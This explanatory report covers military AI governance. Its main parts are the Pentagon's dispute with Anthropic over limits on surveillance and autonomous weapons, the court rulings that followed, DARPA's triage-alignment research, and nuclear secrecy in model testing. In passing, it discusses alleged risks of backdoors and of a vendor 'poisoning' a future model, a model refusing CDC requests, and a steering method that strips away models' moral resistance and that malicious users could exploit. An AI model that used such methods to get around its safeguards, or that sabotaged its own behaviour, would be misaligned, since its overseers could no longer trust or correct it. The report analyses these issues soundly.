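Companies that follow the Code must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, an unredacted copy of their safety plans within five business days of confirming them. Confidentiality rules limit what the public sees. The 2026 amendments require the Office to publish its decisions about the AI systems it supervises, including any fines. They also let bodies that enforce equality law obtain documents through national regulators. None of these requirements apply to excluded systems. If an intelligence service finds that its face-recognition software often misidentifies people from one ethnic group, the Act does not require it to tell anyone.

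## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who decides what a military model may do

The EU leaves military AI to its member states' rules and contracts. In the United States, two federal courts ruled in 2026 on a dispute over a military AI contract. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

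### The Pentagon's own rules

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how they build and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the people involved understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
- Reliable: each system has defined uses, and staff test its safety and effectiveness for those uses.
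- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

These principles protect soldiers and civilians from faulty systems, but they do not rule out any particular military use. For example, a system used to monitor a country's own citizens could satisfy all five.

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each strike. Senior officials review many of these weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

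On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy with a section on "responsible AI" subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning", in line with Trump's order against "woke AI". Under the 2020 principles, officials must check that a system is dependable and that people can stop it. Hegseth's contract rule prevents suppliers from setting their own limits, without adding to those checks.

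### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had not treated either limit as a security risk.

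In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Some of Amodei's reasons were about reliability. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans in surveillance work than the user intended.

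Anthropic also objected on principle. It argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that dropping the limits would betray the company's founding purpose. Better models could remove the worry about reliability, but they would make the worry about surveillance worse because they would make it possible to watch more people.

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers whose products might let someone spy on or sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense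 Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. President Trump and Hegseth responded on social media the next day, and the formal labels followed on 3 March.

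| Measure | Intended effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Every federal agency stops using Anthropic's technology | The California court blocked it |
| Hegseth's post | No military contractor does any business with Anthropic | The California court blocked it |
| Label under a 2010 law | Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon's national security systems | The California court set it aside |
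| Label under a 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors remove Claude from the department's supply chain | The appeals court in Washington upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Hegseth's post went much further than the labels, barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to do this. Its lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

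### What Anthropic could control

Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, made the official case for the label in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors.

Anthropic has three ways to prevent misuse of the commercial version of Claude. It trains the model to follow certain values, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. It has less control over Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. Claude Gov's monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic could enforce the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare only through its contract, not by technical means, and it had no direct view of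 how the Pentagon used the model.

The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company could not shut down or alter a model already on the Pentagon's systems. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers would test before anyone used it. The government then dropped its claim about sabotage during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

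The Pentagon also relied on two incidents. In one, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

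The evidence for deliberate sabotage is therefore very weak. Future versions do pose a risk, because tests cannot cover every situation that might arise in a war, but the Pentagon would face the same risk with any supplier.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in an order filed on 27 August 2026. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. Lin read this to mean covert acts such as planting malicious code. She held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, even if officials find it stubborn or arrogant.

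Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. She cited evidence including Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's complaint that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, and Lin found that it had not shown this.

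The government's other dealings with Anthropic made the security case harder to believe. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security just days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports in the record said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. (A separate export order against the company followed in June.)

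Lin also found procedural faults. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he discussed none in his letters to Congress. Her order left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

### The appeals court's ruling and the dissent

Anthropic had to challenge the second label in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole authority to review exclusions under the 2018 law. The court upheld the label two to one on 25 September. According to its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a supply chain risk under that law can come from "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its function.

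Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that this definition does not require a bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a set of written principles, and builds in restrictions that had stopped some government users' tasks. The lack of a remote off-switch did not change the majority's view, because the Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one through training.

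Judge Karen Henderson dissented. As Bot Mutiny reports, she argued that "manipulate" covers only subversive and deceptive acts because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage". She did not think Congress meant the word to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

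Henderson's reading seems better. Under the majority's reading, a mapping company that openly blocked its software from planning strikes on hospitals could count as a supply chain risk if the secretary found it necessary for national security to exclude the company. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the ruling "troubling" and expects more uncertainty for contractors.

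### Why the courts differed

The rulings differ partly because they involve different statutes. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition, so the same company could be a supply chain risk under one law but not the other.

But the two courts disagreed on free speech. The majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found "no causal connection" between that advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas, who pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits throughout 2024 and 2025 without punishment. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. It acted only when the company refused the contract term.

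That timeline is good evidence that the refusal started the dispute. It does not explain why Michael listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons the risk had increased, or why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from all military contractors. Most plausibly, Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because of the contract term, and its public criticism made the punishment harsher.

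The courts also deferred to the Pentagon to different degrees. Lin wanted evidence of a specific risk and found none. The appeals court majority gave more weight to the danger of a failure in battle. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority also excused the lack of advance warning, which Lin had found unconstitutional. It reasoned that the need for speed justified giving notice afterwards, and that Anthropic had since had a chance to respond and had failed to change Hegseth's mind.

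Neither ruling is likely to be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

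### The case for the Pentagon

A company that decides which lawful operations its model may support is making military policy without answering to voters. Americans can vote out a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut his budget, but neither has such power over Anthropic's chief executive. The problem grows with the number of suppliers, since an operation that depends on four companies' models would have to satisfy four usage policies.

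Commanders also need to know in advance that their tools will work. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If drones attack a base at night, the officer in charge cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a wider role in operations, but needing to make even an occasional call would be a serious weakness in a weapon system.

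These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. Anthropic never contested that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the change. The same reasons are weaker grounds for applying a label that Congress created to deal with sabotage. The D.C. Circuit answered that contractors also build Claude into their work for the Pentagon, and that checking each use would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. That justifies keeping Claude out of certain military systems, but not Trump's order to every civilian agency or Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using Claude in their private business.

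The democratic argument also depends on who decides what is lawful. In practice the government's own lawyers decide first, and if the programme is secret, a court may never review their decision.

### The case for Anthropic

Existing surveillance law took shape when watching people required a lot of labour. An agency that lawfully bought location records for millions of phones could now use a capable model to work out where their owners sleep, worship and go to meetings. Each step might be legal, even though no legislature voted for the result. If the model's supplier refused to allow this use, Congress would at least have time to consider it.

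Developers also know things about their models that customers do not. Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. Similarly, a manufacturer can warn an air force not to fly a plane above a certain height without taking control of the air force's operations. Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is close to the Pentagon's own principle that a system should be reliable for its defined uses.

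The Pentagon knows more about the tasks it has in mind and tests Claude on them, but it knows less about the model than Anthropic, which cannot see what military users ask Claude to do. Neither can therefore judge the risk well alone. A joint test of each proposed use would have addressed the dispute over reliability better than a permanent ban or blanket permission.

The surveillance limit has a different problem, because a private limit lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and a new chief executive could give up the rest. If mass surveillance is wrong, people need a law against it that applies whoever supplies the software. Anthropic's position is most convincing as a stopgap until such a law exists.

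### What other companies accepted

Before the February meeting, xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its model Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after Trump's ban. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allows use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, OpenAI announced an added clause prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

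On paper, OpenAI has limits on the same two subjects as Anthropic, weapons and surveillance, but its weapons limit depends on rules that the government can change. Directive 3000.09 does not require human approval of each strike, and the Pentagon could relax the directive further without breaking the contract. The surveillance clause is firmer, but the word "intentional" may still allow a programme that targets foreigners and incidentally collects Americans' data.

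OpenAI also promised its own technical safeguards. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in the deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business his company had lost, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work.

### Whose judgment a military model follows

A model's response to an officer depends partly on how the company trained it and partly on what the officer asks for. The contract limits what the officer may ask for. Under "any lawful use" terms, the company gives up its say over those limits but still trains the model. The Pentagon's lawyers told the California court that Anthropic could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model whatever the contract allowed. If that is true, signing the contract would not have removed the risk that led the Pentagon to blacklist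 the company.

The legal scholar Doğa Özden draws a different conclusion from the same link between contract and training. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) argues that to satisfy the Pentagon, Anthropic would have had to create new models that would take part in lawful mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Özden compares this to *303 Creative*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not force a web designer to make wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. The comparison depends on whether Claude Gov would have refused such tasks. Lin did not establish this in the California case, and the limits in Anthropic's contract had no technical enforcement.

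If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, ordinary alignment work could count against a supplier. Anthropic trains Claude to respect values such as privacy and political freedom, and the majority treated that training as part of the evidence that the company controls what the model will do. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A company that wants military contracts now has a reason to make its models more obedient to the government, or at least not to disclose when they would disobey.

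Chinese military writers want AI to obey a party, while Hegseth demanded only that the Pentagon be allowed any lawful use. Anthropic could also sue the American government, and it won one of its two cases. But "any lawful use" does not settle what a model should do with an unlawful order. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. If the Pentagon wants a model that never refuses, only the people using it can stop an illegal act, and an autonomous system may act when no one is supervising it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has studied part of this problem by trying to match a machine's decisions to those of trusted people.

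### The five questions for each side

| Question | "Any lawful use" | Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | The United States and its troops | Americans at home; troops and civilians anywhere near an autonomous weapon |
| From which harms? | Enemies, and tools that refuse or fail during an operation | Mass surveillance, and lethal errors by an unreliable model |
| Whose judgment must the system follow? | Commanders', within the law as the government reads it | Commanders', except on two subjects where the company decides |
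| What is left out? | Harmful uses that the law allows | Mass surveillance of foreigners, and attacks that a person approves |
| Who sees the findings? | The Pentagon and the cloud providers that test the model | The same; Anthropic sees only the feedback it receives |

The Pentagon's terms mainly serve state security. They could also serve regime security if a government used lawful surveillance against its critics, but neither court found that officials had planned this. Anthropic's limits are closer to serving general welfare, although the one on surveillance protects only Americans. It doesn't cover a German or Brazilian whose messages Claude sorts for an American intelligence agency.

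The public would normally have learned very little about this, but because Anthropic sued, the government put its whole administrative record on the California court's public docket, including Michael's memo and his emails with Amodei.

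## DARPA's alignment research: matching a machine's decisions to trusted people

Since 2022, DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) programme has studied how a model should choose when several lawful options are open and experienced people would disagree about them. This is a separate problem from which tasks a military model may do, which was the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. ITM has produced the clearest published military definition of alignment, under which a machine is aligned if it makes hard decisions as a trusted human expert would, giving similar weight to the same considerations. Most of the research concerns battlefield triage, where a medic with too little time and too few supplies has to decide whom to treat first.

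DARPA limits the programme to "difficult domains", where trusted decision-makers disagree and "no right answer exists" (quoted in Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*). When it launched the programme, DARPA (2022) planned to have trusted people make such decisions, record the spread of their answers and see where an algorithm's answers fell within it.

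Engineers often judge whether a system deserves trust by its error rate, which cannot be measured for decisions that have no right answer. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) therefore defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The programme's main hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to a machine that decides as they do. The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber defence. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the DARPA contractor Kitware, this phase aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which the machine decides without human supervision.

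### How a medic becomes a target profile

DARPA (2023) gave the job of measuring people to Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology, and the job of building machines to match them to Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research. The researchers start by choosing attributes, which are traits that lead one expert to decide differently from another. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, took six from the psychological literature and from interviews with triage experts. They included fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who have behaved well. A later set comes from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*:

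- Merit focus: how far a medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened.
- Affiliation focus: how far a medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety: how much weight medics give to their own safety when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay: whether a medic looks for more casualties or keeps treating the ones already found.

To measure an attribute, the researchers give people "probes", short scenarios that force a choice. In one probe, a medic might have to choose between treating several moderately injured soldiers and treating one who is close to death. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario. They used fewer and filled the gaps with kernel density estimation, a statistical method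 that turns each answer into a small bump and adds the bumps into a smooth curve.

The curve holds more information than an average. Two medics may both average 0.5 on saving the most lives, even if one always takes a middle course and the other swings between extremes. In an internal test by Cohn and colleagues, most alignment scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1 when the target was a single number, even for machines built to match the target ideally. Using curves as targets separated good matches from bad ones much better.

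### A worked example with two casualties

The simplest way to steer a language model towards a profile is to describe the desired attribute in its instructions. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, instead developed a method in which the model scores each option on each attribute, from 0 to 1, and a formula picks the option closest to the target profile. Kitware used this approach in its triage work.

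Suppose a truck crash injures two people equally badly. Casualty A is a soldier from the medic's unit who caused the crash by speeding, and casualty B is a local civilian the truck hit. The numbers below are invented.

| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus |
|---|---|---|
| Option: treat A first | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Option: treat B first | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Profile of medic 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Profile of medic 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

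The formula is the ordinary distance between two points on a graph:

distance = √[(difference in merit)² + (difference in affiliation)²]

Treating B first is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22 away from medic 1's profile and treating A first is √(0.7² + 0.6²) = 0.92 away, so the machine treats B, the civilian, first. For medic 2, the distances are 0.85 for B and 0.28 for A, so it treats A, the soldier, first. The model's scores are the same in both cases, so an operator can reverse the decision by loading another profile, without running the model again.

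This calculation does not include medical need. If A had only a broken wrist and B was bleeding to death, medic 2's machine would still treat A first, unless the designers added severity as an attribute or the model changed its scores because of it.

Cohn and colleagues then compare a machine's whole pattern of decisions with a person's, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

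P is the person's pattern, Q is the machine's and M is the average of the two. H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a pattern is. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no overlap. If a medic picks the option that saves the most lives in 80% of probes, a machine that does so in 70% has a divergence of 0.01, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.28. The real profiles are curves with many possible values, but the principle is the same.

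### How well models follow a profile

Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios and tested four small open models, all now several generations old. In one scenario, an ambulance worker has already loaded an armed robber when a colleague finds the shop clerk the robber shot, who is in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one. When instructed to value continuing care, Llama 2 13B kept the robber on board.

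The researchers also asked each model the same question ten times, telling it to show a lot of an attribute in five runs and little in the other five. When a run's instruction was the opposite of the target, they counted its answer as a vote against the option it chose. With this voting, Llama 2 13B chose the intended option 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones, compared with about 50% without steering. Falcon 7B stayed at or slightly below 50%.

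These figures measure whether a model does what the scenario writers meant by "high fairness", not whether it matches any actual medic. Each scenario's author labelled the answers, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. Some attributes had very few scenarios, and following protocol had only three.

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, tested newer models on the scenarios Hu and colleagues had used and found little support for the earlier idea that larger models might be easier to align. With simple instructions, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 75%, and a Llama model ten times larger scored 74%. Two versions of Kaleido, a model trained on data about human values, scored 81% and 83%.

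Adams and colleagues tested their scoring method on everyday moral questions and ratings of chatbot answers instead of triage. Small models picked the right answer 55% to 56% of the time across all possible profiles, compared with about 50% for guessing. A 70-billion-parameter model reached 68% on the chatbot ratings.

Adams and colleagues' most important finding for general welfare is that the scoring method largely removed models' resistance to profiles with low values for care, fairness and other morals. Models that received such a profile as an instruction resisted it because their training had made them favour answers with high moral scores. Removing that resistance makes the machine copy whoever supplies the profile more faithfully, but it also takes away a safeguard if that person is cruel. They acknowledge that malicious users could exploit similar methods.

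### Whether people delegate to a machine that decides like them

Cohn and colleagues first tested this with 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, and found that alignment did not significantly predict trust. The team blamed the small number of probes and unclear scenarios, so for the next study it added injury scores to show participants which patients were likely to survive. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for decisions about saving the most lives, but not for those about patients' future quality of life. When the researchers reanalyzed the results with a new measure of these two attributes, alignment was predictive for both. They developed the new measure after seeing the old one fail, so the quality-of-life result needs to be confirmed with new data.

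Other studies support this. Smith and colleagues showed triage decisions to 263 civilians without medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the machine made the same choice as the participant. But laypeople's trust poorly predicts how a trained medic would behave.

McVay and colleagues studied a more relevant group, 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions from a machine with a similar profile, one with a very different profile and one with no profile. Alignment predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22, or roughly 5% of the variation in ratings. When participants had to choose between the aligned machine and the one without a profile, they chose the aligned machine 85% of the time. That meets the goal for the second phase, which Kitware describes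 as raising this preference from 60% to 85%. The weak correlation is compatible with the strong preference because participants had to pick one machine even if they trusted both almost equally.

Britain has tried the method too. In October 2025 its defence laboratory, Dstl, ran trials with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton, using desktop scenarios and virtual reality. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants decided whether to delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Hiding this keeps general attitudes to AI from distorting the ratings, but it also means the trial cannot show whether medics would knowingly delegate to a machine.

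A larger problem is that willingness to delegate does not measure whether delegating is wise. People may trust a machine because it shares their mistakes. Holbrook and Wagner (2025), in *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust*, argue that an aligned AI will often need to detect and counter people's excessive trust in it. A machine that did this well might score worse on DARPA's main measure. Even a machine that shares a medic's values exactly may misread a pulse. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate would also consider how accurate a machine's beliefs are and what actions it can take.

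### ASIMOV and the commander's intent

DARPA has a second programme on military ethics, which covers autonomous weapons and other systems. It began with a call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). ASIMOV's researchers are building measures of how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. Readiness includes whether the system would follow its commander's intent, a statement of what an operation should achieve that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits events.

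Suppose a commander orders a drone to stop an enemy supply truck. The ethical difficulty is low on an empty road. It rises if the truck parks beside a school, and again if the drone loses contact with its operator. With a good scale for measuring this difficulty, a tester could report that the drone is ready for the empty road but not for the school. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares such a scale to the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is. Keller also links the programme to the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI.

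In December 2024 DARPA announced contracts with seven groups, each with a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales. Another went to the company CoVar, for $8 million according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing to*.

DARPA describes the standard in two ways that may conflict. Its December announcement refers to weapons that follow "human ethical norms", while its programme page, *ASIMOV*, refers to readiness "within the context of military operational values". An army may value completing a mission quickly even when a slower approach would spare more bystanders. A benchmark has to weight each consideration, so the people who set the weights decide what counts as ethical.

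*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) deals with this weighting problem in military simulations, which can generate far more options than a person could judge one by one. It assumes that someone has already found acceptable indicators for the ethical attributes. This leaves much of the hardest part unsolved, because people often disagree about what counts as a harm.

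### Experts, users, the public and humanity

Researchers outside the military usually define alignment without naming a particular person. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from UK AISI, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the problem as ensuring that AI systems behave "in ways that humans prefer". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the field's aim as AI that acts reliably on the values of "one or more humans", and criticises terms such as "human values" as imprecise. The choice of humans makes a large practical difference:

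| Aligned to | How developers learn what to aim for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted expert | Decision probes | The expert may be wrong |
| A commander | Orders and stated intent | The commander may be wrong, or the order illegal |
| Users | Ratings of a model's answers | Other people affected by an answer have no say |
| The public | Surveys or votes | A majority may neglect a minority |
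| Humanity | No agreed method | Too vague to test directly |

Adams and colleagues point out that training on users' ratings normally produces a model that fits average preferences. If half of all medics would always treat the worst injured first and the other half would aim to save the most lives, a model fitted to the average would match neither group. ITM's method keeps the two groups separate.

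Aligning a model to groups of the public is harder. Ravichandran and colleagues also steered models to answer opinion polls as Americans of a given region, education level or income would. Accuracy rose from 48% to 54% for one model and hardly at all for another, so these traits helped the models little in predicting a person's opinions. Probes are better evidence because they record an individual's own choices.

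DARPA's definition has two advantages over the civilian ones. It specifies the values at stake, so anyone who sees an affiliation score of 0.7 in a profile can object to it. It also measures disagreement between experts instead of averaging it out. The source of an ITM profile is an identifiable person or group, unlike the unspecified "humans" in China's loss-of-control guidance.

### Whether the trusted person is right

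A machine that faithfully matches a medic's decisions also reproduces the medic's prejudices. Cohn and colleagues warn that a machine matched to someone who cares strongly about quality of life might give patients with severe disabilities a low priority. *Position* (2026), which argues for AI that mirrors human reasoning, includes a survey about allocating kidneys when staff are short. One option in the survey is an AI that corrects errors and biases the user would be prone to. Such an AI would sometimes have to disagree with the trusted person, which would count as a failure under ITM's alignment score.

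The law of war already rules out some profiles. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which wounded soldiers, including enemy soldiers, are treated. In the British trial, the question about affiliation involved patients with comparable injuries, so a preference for one's own side worked only as a tie-breaker. But in a scenario that Ravichandran and colleagues describe, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief has the worse injuries. A model steered towards moral desert treated the other person first, citing that person's "moral merit". The method worked as designed, but an army medic who made a more badly wounded prisoner wait for that reason would be breaking the convention.

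DARPA's researchers could reply that human medics already have these biases, and that writing them down makes them easier to control. This is a good argument if somebody then sets limits. An army could, for example, fix affiliation at zero in every profile. Cohn and colleagues propose a similar limit, under which personal profiles would add to the official medical rules but never override them. ITM also has advisers on ethics and law.

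The limits will matter more if the method spreads beyond medicine. Cohn and colleagues suggest applying it to rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force. A biased profile in triage delays someone's treatment, but if a profile used in decisions to fire gives little weight to people outside the unit, it could lead to the deaths of civilians, who take no part in choosing the trusted expert.

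### The five questions applied to DARPA's programmes

ITM mainly protects wounded soldiers, and its cyber work is meant to protect computer networks. Civilians and enemy soldiers benefit if a machine treats them fairly, but the definition of alignment does not require it to. ASIMOV gives them more protection if its measures of ethical difficulty count harm to them.

The two programmes address deaths from slow or overloaded medical care, and autonomous systems that act unethically or against their commanders' wishes. In ITM, the machine must follow the judgment of a trusted person, and in ASIMOV, that of a commander. Neither programme currently serves regime security, although the same methods could match a machine's decisions to a loyal party official's as easily as to a medic's.

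ITM does not test whether the trusted person is right. It also leaves out what that person owes to the enemy and to civilians, and what the patients want. McVay and colleagues list decision support for patients, with treatment that reflects the patients' own priorities, as a possible future use.

The findings are unusually open for military research. Kitware counts 60 publications from its part of ITM and has released its code. Hu and colleagues published their scenarios, and *DecisionFlow* (2025), a later paper on decision-making by language models, uses the same six attributes. Cohn and colleagues reported the study in which alignment failed to predict trust, which lets outsiders judge the later successes more fairly. Publication still depends on official permission, and their paper carries a notice approving it for public release. A hospital can now use the methods without any connection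 to the Pentagon, so research meant for soldiers may also help civilian patients.

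## Testing AI models for nuclear knowledge under secrecy law

DARPA's contractors could publish the triage scenarios they used to test language models, but nobody could lawfully publish a serious test of whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, because American law makes the correct answers secret. The law also bars an AI company's ordinary testers from holding an answer key, so they cannot reliably tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one stated confidently. Since 2024 Anthropic has left this testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads and works to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

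### Secret from the moment of creation

Most classified information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nuclear information is secret unless an official declassifies it. The Act calls this nuclear information Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes whatever the government has declassified, which includes much of the physics that students learn.

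An encyclopedia article, also titled *Restricted Data*, explains that people have read the Act's words "all data" to mean that atomic information is "born classified", even if no government agency created it. On that reading, a physicist without clearance who worked out a weapon design at home would have created classified information. A language model's answer might also be born classified, although the Act's drafters almost certainly did not anticipate chatbots.

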